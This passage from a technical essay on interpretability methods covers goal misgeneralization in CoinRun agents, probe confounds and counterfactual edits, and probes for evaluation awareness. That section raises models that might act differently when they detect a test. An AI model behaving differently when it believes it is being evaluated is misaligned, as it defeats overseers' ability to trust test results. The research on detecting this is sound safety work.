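Conflict cases can also test an agent trained by reward, where the candidates are goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right end" required the same moves. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

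An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Better survival skills could explain the small difference.

Failure to get the coin is also ambiguous, because an agent that falls into lava reveals little about its goal. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some goal R, and the other treats it as a device that follows a fixed policy d:

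p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or policy. In a test in a small grid world, a policy that walked reliably to where the goal used to be had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck when started elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. For a goal-directed path, p(τ|R) η(R) then ranks the candidate goals. The sums become intractable in large environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a check that takes less computation: it scores agents on the rival goal as well as the intended one. An agent that scores well on the rival goal has kept its skills.

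Langosco and colleagues also looked at an internal variable, the estimate of future reward produced by the "critic" in their training method. Across 950 images, this estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable to distinguish the goal of reaching the wall from the goal of going right. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times. Someone who looked only at the critic's estimates would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

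In another of their experiments, an agent had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. It relied more on colour than on shape, as Hermann and Lampinen's classifiers had.

A few training cases where the candidates conflict can change the outcome. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels made agents much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level sought the coin throughout the level. Maze agents, rewarded for reaching cheese, needed more variation and kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. These results are useful for training, but they don't show what the original agents were tracking, because the retrained agents are different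 networks.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. It proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal outside those situations, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

That argument should also apply to agents built on language models, but a CoinRun-style test of one would be harder to interpret. Langosco and colleagues knew that no training level had put the coin anywhere else. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before it is trained as an agent, and that text may well describe the supposedly new conflict. The model's choice could then reflect something it had already learned about such cases.

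### Training classifiers to disagree

In all of these tests, somebody had to think of the rival candidates first. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a way to find some of them automatically. In their running example, the labeled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier could use either the animal or the background to label them. The method also needs unlabeled pictures from the setting where people will use the classifier, including some of cows on sand.

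It trains several classifiers on top of one shared network, by minimising

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The first term is each classifier's error on the labeled pictures. The second is the mutual information between the answers ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ that two classifiers give on the unlabeled pictures. The third discourages a classifier from giving nearly everything the same label, by comparing its mix of answers with an expected mix p(y). The λs set the weight of each term.

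Penalizing mutual information works better here than rewarding disagreement. A classifier that gave the opposite of another's answer to every unlabeled picture would disagree with it completely while using the same property, but their mutual information would be as high as if one were an exact copy of the other.

In the black-cat example, suppose the unlabeled pictures contain equal numbers of all four kinds of animal. Among the four candidates in the first table, "cat" and "black" have zero mutual information, while every other pair has at least 0.12 bit. The second term would therefore favour a pair of classifiers in which one detects cats and the other detects colour. But if the unlabeled pictures contained only white cats and black dogs, "cat" and "black" would be exact opposites, and the same term would penalise the pair that the researcher wants.

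In the second stage, a person labels the pictures on which the classifiers disagree most, and the method keeps the most accurate classifier. One labelled picture, such as a cow on sand, can be enough. In a harder test, the training pictures showed waterbirds only over water and land birds only over land. With 16 labels, the method reached 82.4 per cent accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Two classifiers trained in the ordinary way reached 34.8 per cent, and using labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0 per cent, presumably because neither had learned to classify by the bird itself. On photographs of celebrities, the method reached only 55 per cent, and several rivals did better when tuned with extra labels.

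The labels in the second stage don't help much in studying an existing network, because they select the classifier the labeler wants, which may use a different rule from the network's. The first stage is more useful because it shows which rules the training data allow. It also provides pictures on which the classifiers disagree, which can be used to test the original network.

### Whether the variable meant that all along

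Armstrong himself raises the main objection to these tests when he discusses Quine's rabbit. Even if a situation far outside a speaker's experience separated "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", we would be unsure whether the speaker's symbol had meant one of them all along or whether he was extending it to a new case.

A trained network's weights already determine how it will respond to a white cat, but that response may depend on a different property than its responses to ordinary pictures do.

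In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found networks in which the two differ. They trained 270 small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training strings. The counting rule labels a string true if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. All the networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "())(".

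Many networks followed one of the two rules, at least approximately, but 18 instead answered "true" if the string began with an opening parenthesis and "false" otherwise. Their output can't have followed this rule all along, because the rule mislabels half of the false strings in the familiar data, and these networks labeled nearly all of them correctly. Li and colleagues suspect a mechanism left over from early in training, which the networks had learned to suppress only on familiar strings.

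The response to a conflict case is therefore not enough by itself, and the best additional evidence comes from familiar data. In some of the networks, an attention head (a component that gives some input positions more weight than others) separated the positions that break the nesting rule from the rest. Li and colleagues looked for such heads using familiar strings only. Of the two- and three-layer networks that had one, 96 per cent followed the nesting rule on most conflict strings. The heads were present in 68 per cent of all the networks that did so. In these networks, the head was a sign of the nesting rule that could be found before any test on a conflict case, but it was only a sign, since disabling the attention patterns made some of the networks follow the rule more closely.

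This evidence also helps with a weakness in the conflict cases. Every properly nested string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so the two rules conflict only on strings that have equal numbers but are badly nested. The nesting rule's answer to these is always "false", so a network that answered "false" to anything unusual would match the nesting rule on every conflict case.

Retraining copies of a network is another way to investigate the objection, but the results are less decisive than they may seem. Li and colleagues also studied 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. The training sentences fit two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who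 doesn't sing dance?" The models differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. All were perfect on familiar sentences, but they split into two groups on sentences where the rules give different questions. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), copies diverged even though they began with identical weights and differed only in how the training examples were batched. In two setups, one or two of the five copies did much worse than the others on unfamiliar images.

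When copies split like this, the training data and architecture haven't determined the referent. An individual copy may still follow its own rule on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the split doesn't show that it is merely extending a symbol. Agreement between copies doesn't rule that out either. In a group of 30 networks with one layer and no penalty on large weights, the 18 that went by the first parenthesis gave nearly identical answers, but their agreement shows only that they handled unfamiliar strings in the same way.

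A researcher could get better evidence by lightening a cat's fur in small steps, starting with the shades that occurred in training. If the output already weakens between jet black and dark brown, colour affects it on familiar pictures too. If it stays constant across the familiar shades and then drops suddenly, something else may determine the output outside that range.

The result can also depend on when in training the network is tested. Networks that ended up with the nesting rule often settled on it long after they had mastered the familiar strings, so two saved versions of the same network could be equally accurate on those strings but follow different rules on the conflict cases.

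### When the candidate has no clear value

A candidate is sometimes undefined in a new setting. For example, it isn't obvious that an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin shows a cat. Geirhos and colleagues told their participants that there was no right or wrong answer, and the scores depend only on which photographs supplied the shape and the texture. The results can therefore show whether a network follows shape or texture, but not that it is mistaken about cats.

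The permeable wall in CoinRun similarly split the candidate "the end of the level". In ordinary levels, this phrase meant both the wall and the farthest point the agent could reach. Once the agent could walk through the wall, those were different places, so Langosco and colleagues had to test "wall" and "right" separately. Splitting a vague candidate this way is often the best solution.

Some concepts can be extended to unfamiliar cases in many ways. Armstrong's example is "good", which has a fairly clear meaning for humans in familiar circumstances. If it is extended to all agents, it could become a narrow, well-defined quantity or a broad notion that keeps most of the everyday associations. A network that matches only one of these extensions hasn't necessarily learned the wrong meaning.

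A conflict case can also fail because one of the conflicting properties isn't there. Kim and colleagues show a picture made from the shape of a bear and the texture of a clock in which the bear isn't visible. The records still list "bear" as its shape, but we can't tell from the answer "clock" whether the network favours texture.

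## Varying one candidate while holding the other fixed

A picture of a cat with elephant skin differs from an ordinary cat picture in texture, colour and often background, so any of these could explain the network's output. A more controlled test starts with an ordinary input and changes one candidate referent while holding the other fixed, for example by lightening the fur in a picture of a black cat.

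This kind of test suits probes particularly well because a probe can mix two properties without losing accuracy, as Klein's score T + αN does. In the restaurant reviews, T is good service and N is good food. If α is 0.6, rewriting only the remarks about food moves the score by 60 per cent of the average difference in score between good and bad service.

Accuracy can hide more than this if the test data contain the same correlation as the training data. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose food and service agree in nine reviews out of ten and α is 1.5, so that the score depends more on food than on service. The score ranks a review with good service below one with bad service only if the first has bad food and the second has good food. That happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of such pairs, so the AUROC is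 still 0.99.

### Discriminant validity

Psychologists have the same difficulty with questionnaires. Anxious people are often depressed as well, so scores on a good anxiety questionnaire will correlate with depression. This correlation isn't a fault in the questionnaire, but it would be a fault if depressed people scored higher than equally anxious people who weren't depressed. A measure has discriminant validity to the extent that it doesn't depend on a related property when the property it is meant to measure is held fixed. Convergent evidence complements this by showing that the score changes when the intended property does.

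Klein tests both in probes with counterfactual edits, which rewrite a text so that one property changes and the other stays the same. The main measure is nuisance sensitivity:

CF_N = (average change in score when an edit flips only N) / (average score for T = 1 − average score for T = 0)

The averages in the denominator come from texts in which T and N are uncorrelated. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits had no net effect on the score, and a sensitivity of 1 means they moved it as far as changing the target would. For the score T + αN, the sensitivity is exactly α. It is positive when the score moves in the direction expected from the training correlation, such as when better food raises the "service" score.

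Two other measures take less work because they need labels for the nuisance but no edits. Leakage is how well the score separates the two values of N among texts with the same T. It detects a dependence on N but doesn't measure its size, since a noiseless score of T + 0.01N would have the same leakage as T + 0.6N. Conflict accuracy is the AUROC for T on texts where T and N disagree. It is low for a probe that follows the nuisance, but it doesn't measure validity, because the score −N would have a perfect AUROC on those texts without tracking T at all.

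### Making edits that change only one thing

Klein fitted probes to two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, without changing the models' weights, and used four settings. The first was the restaurant reviews, which crowd workers had edited. In the second, the probe had to distinguish surgeons from nurses in short biographies, and the nuisance was gender. A language model edited each biography by swapping the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. The last two settings used Amazon product reviews, where the target was negative sentiment and the nuisance was either negation or a reference to the writer. For these reviews, a language model generated paraphrases, such as "fails" for "doesn't work", and Klein used a word list to confirm that the nuisance had changed.

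Edits like these can easily change something else, so two language models judged every pair of texts without being told which text had been edited or what the edit was supposed to change. Klein kept an edit only if both judges rated the target as unchanged and reported no other major change of meaning and no loss of fluency. For the Amazon reviews, the strength of the opinion also had to stay the same. Together, the judges accepted 93 per cent of the edits to biographies but only 41 per cent of those to restaurant reviews.

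The restaurant reviews came with human labels, which were used to check the judges. By those labels, 94 per cent of the accepted edits had changed what they were meant to change and nothing else that mattered, compared with 83 per cent of all the edits. The filter also rejected half of the good edits. Klein then planted known errors in edits that had already passed. Together, the two judges let through at most 10 per cent of the texts with a reversed opinion, a changed occupation or garbled wording, but they often missed or accepted changes to minor facts.

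Some nuisances are hard to vary on their own. Klein also tried to vary which group an online comment mentioned while keeping its toxicity fixed, for instance by replacing "Muslim" with "Christian", but the judges rejected most of these swaps. Changing the group can change the claim, as when a sentence about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple is edited to make the couple straight. When no acceptable edit exists, a researcher has to compare different texts, with less assurance that everything else is equal.

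Rewording a text can also move the scores by itself. To measure this, Klein made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and change neither the target nor the nuisance. These edits moved the scores by a median of 1 to 6 per cent of the distance between the classes. This comparison is weaker for the restaurant reviews than for the other settings, because the placebo edits were smaller than the crowd workers' rewrites.

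### Equally accurate, unequally sensitive

In each setting, Klein fitted 70 ordinary probes across seven layers, using several standard methods. The target and nuisance agreed in 90% of the texts used for fitting. The table includes only the probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one.

| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen2.5-7B | Sensitivity, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 54–83% | 25–63% |
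| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 9–42% | 11–33% |
| Negative sentiment | First person | 11–22% | 6–25% |
| Negative sentiment | Negation | 3–12% | 2–11% |

For the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were as accurate as the best. Someone choosing among these by accuracy could therefore pick one that responds four times as strongly to gender as another. Gender and profession are also correlated in the original biographies, where about 85 per cent of the surgeons are men and 91 per cent of the nurses are women, so a researcher who used them unaltered would train probes under nearly the same conditions.

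More accurate probes were not consistently more or less sensitive to the nuisance. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the setting and model. Convergent evidence didn't help either, because a probe can respond fully to the concept it is named after and almost as much to another. Every restaurant probe close to the best in accuracy responded to edits about the service by 84 to 119 per cent of the distance between the classes, but responses to edits about the food ranged from −10 to 89 per cent.

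### Breaking the tie in the training data

When Klein trained on texts without the correlation, the probes with near-best accuracy had a net sensitivity of at most 8 per cent, in either direction, for gender, negation and the first person. The restaurant probes for Qwen kept a net sensitivity of 2 to 28 per cent. This understates how much the food still mattered, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. The median net shift was 7 per cent, but the median size of the individual shifts, ignoring direction, was 25 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for placebo edits.

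Even with balanced training data, a probe for one variable can respond to another if the network's directions for the two variables are not perpendicular. Suppose a network's activations are x = Tu + Nv + noise, where u and v are directions of length 1, and a probe reads the position along u. Increasing T by 1 raises the score by 1, while increasing N by 1 changes it by u·v, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the network's directions for food and service have a cosine of 0.7, this probe has a nuisance sensitivity of 0.7 however well its training texts are balanced. It would probably still be accurate. In Klein's simulations with balanced data, bringing the two directions closer together raised the sensitivity of ordinary probes by more than 0.8 but changed their accuracy by at most 0.03.

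A probe can avoid this by tilting away from v, but this weakens the signal it gets from u. One way to tilt it is to estimate the direction along which the nuisance varies among texts with the same target, and remove that direction from the activations before fitting the probe. With correlated training data, this reduced Qwen's sensitivity to gender from 22 to 7 per cent and to the first person from 17 to 7 per cent, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Its sensitivity to food fell from 83 to 34 per cent, which is still high.

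Conflict accuracy also helped in choosing among trained probes. Picking the probe with the highest conflict accuracy, instead of the highest ordinary accuracy, lowered nuisance sensitivity wherever it had been substantial, and reduced AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. This method requires someone to identify and label the nuisance first.

That requirement is also the study's main limitation. Klein examined only one named nuisance per setting, so a probe that ignores gender may still depend on the length of the biography or the name of the hospital. All the probes were linear, and both models were small. The negation edits are the least trustworthy part. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted edits and flagged 12 to 22 per cent as faulty, mostly because adding a negation had weakened the opinion.

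### Horse detectors trained without horses

For pictures, the most common nuisance is the background. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted linear probes for 148 kinds of object to the activations of ResNet-50. They trained each probe on 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that didn't. The activations have far more dimensions than there were training pictures, so for every probe, many different directions could have separated those pictures perfectly.

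The probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy on new pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then trained a second probe for each object without using any pictures of that object. For horses, they ran the original probe on pictures without horses, collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses, and trained the second probe to distinguish these from other pictures without horses. The second probes averaged 74 per cent accuracy on pictures of the real objects. The average cosine between an object's two probes was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

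The experiment shows that a probe can reach 74 per cent using features that can be present without a horse. It doesn't show that the original probes detected mainly scenery. The horse probe might classify a cow as a horse because of the cow's legs and body, which are part of what a horse looks like, and the rival would learn these features along with the pasture.

To separate the effect of the object from that of its surroundings, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues kept the object and replaced the background with a random picture. The accuracy of the standard probes fell from 83 to 55 per cent, close to guessing. Probes trained to match the object's outline were less accurate on ordinary pictures, at 63 per cent, but fell only to 59. Even the best method they tried reached just 61 per cent on the new backgrounds, so some of the drop may come from ResNet-50 itself, which may not represent an object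 clearly against an unusual background.

Additional training pictures made the standard probes more accurate, because a classifier can adjust to a few counterexamples, such as horses on a beach. Another common method subtracts the average activations for pictures without the object from the average for pictures with it. This method didn't improve with more pictures, presumably because a few counterexamples hardly change an average.

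### Is this a test, or does it only look like one?

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because if a model behaved differently during tests, the results would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Several groups have therefore trained probes to detect this distinction in a model's activations, often using questions from well-known benchmarks and people's requests to chatbots.

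These two sets of texts differ in layout as well as purpose. Benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as a question followed by four lettered options, while people write to chatbots however they like. "Somebody is testing the model" and "this has the layout of a benchmark question" therefore describe nearly the same texts in the probing data. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorts the signs of a test that models mention in their written reasoning, using categories from earlier work by Needham and colleagues. Models sometimes point to artificial details such as mock websites, sometimes name a familiar benchmark, and sometimes infer from the context that somebody is assessing their abilities. A probe could respond to any of these signs, so they are candidates too.

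Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context by assembling all four combinations:

- benchmark questions from three collections, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K
- ordinary requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations
- the same kind of ordinary request after a language model had rewritten it as a multiple-choice question or a structured word problem
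- the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations, as a stand-in for a test in casual form

The standard probe was trained on only the first two groups. A second probe, which Devbunova calls paired, was trained on all four, so the format no longer predicted the answer. Both read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at its 25th layer. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation.

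| Prompts | Intended answer | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines of test dialogues | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe looked almost perfect on the groups it was trained on. But rewriting requests as multiple-choice questions changed nearly all of its "ordinary use" labels to "evaluation". Putting requests into formal academic language without changing their layout had practically no effect, so the probe probably isn't responding to formal tone or to rewriting in general. The results were nearly the same at every layer that Devbunova reports.

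Two other nuisances could have distorted the results. The benchmark questions were originally longer than the chat requests, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova selected requests with a matching range of lengths. The language model that rewrote the requests had also sometimes filled in an answer. The standard probe classified 55 to 70 per cent of the rewritten requests as evaluation with those answers included, and about 94 per cent without them. The uncleaned data would therefore have made the probe look less dependent on format than it was.

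### What the paired probe found

The paired probe's results suggest that Llama's activations contain something that distinguishes tests from ordinary requests regardless of layout. Devbunova concludes that the probe learned the underlying concept. The results are good evidence that it learned something other than format, but weaker evidence that it learned "evaluation".

The main reason for doubt is that the design separated a prompt's purpose from its layout but not from its source. Both groups of ordinary prompts came from ShareGPT, one of them rewritten, and neither group of evaluation prompts did, so "this request came from ShareGPT" coincides with "ordinary use" in all four groups. A probe could use the things that people typically ask chatbots about, which survive a change of layout. Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups, which can't rule this out,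 but testing it on prompts from new sources could.

The casual test prompts raise a different problem. The first line of a conversation rarely shows that somebody is testing a model, even if the line comes from a benchmark, so it is understandable that the standard probe classifies such lines as ordinary use. The paired probe's perfect score on them is more puzzling than reassuring, because if nothing in the text reveals a test, the paired probe must be responding to something else about these lines. Devbunova treats this group as an approximation.

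Both probes also received 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing a model's safety, and classified them all as ordinary use. These are test prompts by origin, but they are written as plain requests, so a reader who didn't know the collections might take them for real ones. Either way, the paired probe doesn't track "this text comes from an evaluation" in general.

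Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) come closer to an independent test in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They fitted probes to contrasting prompts from elsewhere and tested them on Devbunova's four-way collection. For ten Gemma models, the best layer's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that some signal remains after controlling for format, but that it is far weaker than the paired probe's scores imply. Each figure is also the highest among at least 25 layers, and the average over all layers ranged from 0.46 to 0.60.

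When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly whether prompts from this collection were tests, the best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of 0.62. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.68 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.51 on this collection, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.64 to 0.49. Both models correctly classified more than 90% of the benchmark questions but almost none of the ordinary requests in benchmark format, as the standard probe had.

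Nayan and colleagues also report that a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), and that it kept that score when they altered the prompts in ways that pushed the model's own answers below chance. They take this as evidence that the model has a representation of evaluation that doesn't depend on format, but a probe for format would have kept its score too. The alterations for which they list scores added the same instructions before or after every prompt and left the original question and its multiple-choice options in place.

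The test items among those SAD prompts are multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993 using a simple classifier that only counted words and had no access to any language model's activations. Words such as "choices" indicated a test, and words such as "write" and "message" indicated a request. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595. A probe's high score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model represents being tested.

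A better comparison is with a direction that carries no information about evaluation. Noël built such directions for a published study that had paired each prompt with a contrasting version and used the average difference between the two as its direction. Noël randomly chose whether to reverse each difference before averaging, which removed the link to evaluation and left the rest of the method unchanged. Across four models and two ways of presenting the prompts, these scrambled directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published scores. They scored this high partly because the published score takes the best layer and ignores which class comes out higher, so an uninformative direction has several dozen chances to score well.

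### The wording of the prompt as a nuisance

Matched pairs of prompts should avoid most of the problems with format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 such pairs. Each pair presents the same task twice, once as a user's request for help and once with an explicit reference to a test. The two versions have the same style, length and topic. According to the paper, a probe built this way is unlikely to capture unrelated features.

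Noël's main experiment gives a reason for more caution. It combined six texts that announce an evaluation with six that describe ordinary use, making 36 pairs. The same task, byte for byte, followed every text. For each pair, Noël subtracted the average activations under the ordinary text from those under the evaluation text, which gave 36 directions per model, all supposedly for the same concept. If the directions captured a model's representation of being tested, the choice of text should hardly matter.

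The choice of texts strongly affected the direction. Two directions calculated from the same pair of texts but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. About 27 per cent of the variation in the directions was common to all the pairs, 40 per cent was specific to the evaluation text and 32 per cent to the ordinary one. In the score T + αN, the nuisance is everything that a particular announcement conveys besides the fact of a test, and it makes up most of the direction. Using more tasks won't remove this nuisance, because every task comes with the same announcement.

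The choice of contrast text can also change how models compare. Noël scored four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the SAD prompts. One evaluation text told the model that supervisors were watching the session. Scores rose with model size when this text was contrasted with one about an agent midway through a job (correlation 0.94), but fell when it was contrasted with one about a private chat (correlation −0.82). Across all 36 pairs of texts, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies had disagreed about whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with scale, and both results lie within this range.

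Noël expresses the reliability of such a comparison, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance due to real differences between models, σ²_mw is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, σ²_mi is the same for different sets of tasks, and σ²_res is what remains. The number of wordings is k and the number of task sets is n. With one of each, the reliability was 0.018. Adding task sets without limit would raise it only to 0.021, while adding wordings without limit would raise it to 0.54. Reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take nine or ten wordings if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. These estimates are based on only four models. Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families and again found both positive and negative correlations, though the figures differed.

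Supporting a claim like the one in the title of *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* therefore requires testing several wordings and using data that separate format from context. The paper's materials include SAD and a comparison of GSM8K maths problems with real chatbot conversations. In both, the tests are also formatted like tests, so these materials don't separate the two.

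Models may still represent being tested, and Noël doesn't claim otherwise. The 27 per cent that the directions share could be that representation. If the parts specific to each text are independent of one another, averaging all 36 directions would raise the shared part to about 70 per cent and make a considerably better probe than any single pair.

The average would still include whatever else the evaluation texts have in common. Of the texts Noël prints in full, the evaluation text describes supervisors reading the session, and the three for ordinary use each say that nobody is grading or reviewing the exchange. "Somebody is checking this" therefore fits these texts as well as "this is a test". A real customer's conversation monitored by company staff would be a conflict case for those two candidates, and so would a test that nobody is watching.

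## Intervening on the internal variable

A probe can accurately read a property that the network doesn't use. Editing the input doesn't reveal this, because the edit can change both the probe's score and the network's answer without either depending on the other. To find out whether the network uses an internal variable, a researcher has to change the variable itself during a run and see what happens to the output. Theories that tie content to function treat such use as part of representing something. *Representation in large language models* recommends altering a state to learn whether a system can use the information in it.

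### Ablation, steering and interchange

Ablation removes a variable, for instance by setting a neuron to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the output changes, something later in the network depended on that neuron. But this doesn't show whether the neuron stood for "cat" or "black", which is the same problem Harding raises about deleting directions.

Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction. The usual method replaces the activations x with

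x′ = x + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength of the push. If a chatbot refuses more requests as α grows, the direction gives the researcher some control over refusals. It doesn't follow that the network has a variable for refusal. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out, v may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut outside the network's natural computation.

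An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces the variable's value in one run with its value from another. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the variable's value. She then runs the network on a second input, the base, substitutes the recorded value, and lets the computation continue.

Suppose an animal classifier's output depends on an internal variable V, which stands for either "cat" or "black". If we copy V from a black cat (the source) into a run on a white dog (the base), the output should turn on under either interpretation. If the source is a white cat instead, the output should turn on if V stands for "cat" and stay off if it stands for "black". Interchange interventions therefore also need conflict cases, where the two interpretations predict different outputs.

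A successful intervention shows that changing the variable is enough to change the output, at least on the inputs tested. It doesn't show that the variable is necessary, because another part of the network may be able to have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond what the method had established, often because of words such as "encodes".

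### Testing for a simpler algorithm

A claim about one variable is often part of a larger claim about how the network works. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have used with children and chimpanzees. A child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces. The answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

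One algorithm for the puzzle uses two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the shapes match and 0 if they don't, and B₂ does the same for the faces. The answer is "yes" when B₁ = B₂.

Suppose a neural network also solves the puzzle, and a researcher suspects that a certain group of neurons has the same role as B₁. She picks a base input with matching shapes and different faces, for which the right answer is "no", and a source input with different shapes. In the algorithm, copying B₁ from the source to the base makes both variables 0, so the answer becomes "yes". The network passes the test if copying the neurons' activations from the source to the base also changes its answer to "yes".

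Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of these tests that the network passes:

IIA = (pairs of inputs for which network and algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

An IIA of 1 means that every swap tested had the effect the algorithm predicts. A lower score should be compared with the score of neurons that have no influence on the answer. If the shapes match in half of the inputs and the researcher draws her pairs at random, B₁ has the same value in the base and the source half of the time. In those cases the algorithm predicts no change, so neurons with no influence would score 0.5.

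Causal abstraction is the more general relation that these tests check. It holds between a network L and an algorithm H if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i. Run(Lᵢ) is the state of the network after the intervention, τ translates network states into states of the algorithm, and ω translates each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same state as making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues propose that a network implements an algorithm when this relation holds, possibly after a change of coordinates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, note that IIA is a weaker standard, because full causal abstraction also has to account for the network's remaining states.

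The choice of coordinates can determine whether the variables are found. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the two shapes, coded as numbers. The neurons' values are equal exactly when the shapes match, so together they play the part of B₁. In a network trained on the same kind of puzzle, no set of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but the variables could be found after rotating the layer's activation space, which replaces individual neurons with directions. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation by gradient descent, but the result may fit only the inputs used to find it.

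If the network implements the algorithm and we already know what its inputs represent, the direction corresponding to B₂ naturally means "these two faces have the same expression". But if a detector for smiles might equally well be a detector for upturned lines, B₂ could just as well mean "these two lines curve the same way".

Errors raise a related difficulty. Suppose the network treats one pair of different faces as a match. We could say that it implements the algorithm imperfectly and misrepresents this pair, or we could write a second algorithm that includes the exception, which the network would implement perfectly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for instance if the larger system treats the odd answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. As with "dog or horse in poor light", we can say that the network misrepresents something only if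 we have a reason to prefer some descriptions over others.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The best-known case of researchers renaming an internal variable comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colour of every disc.

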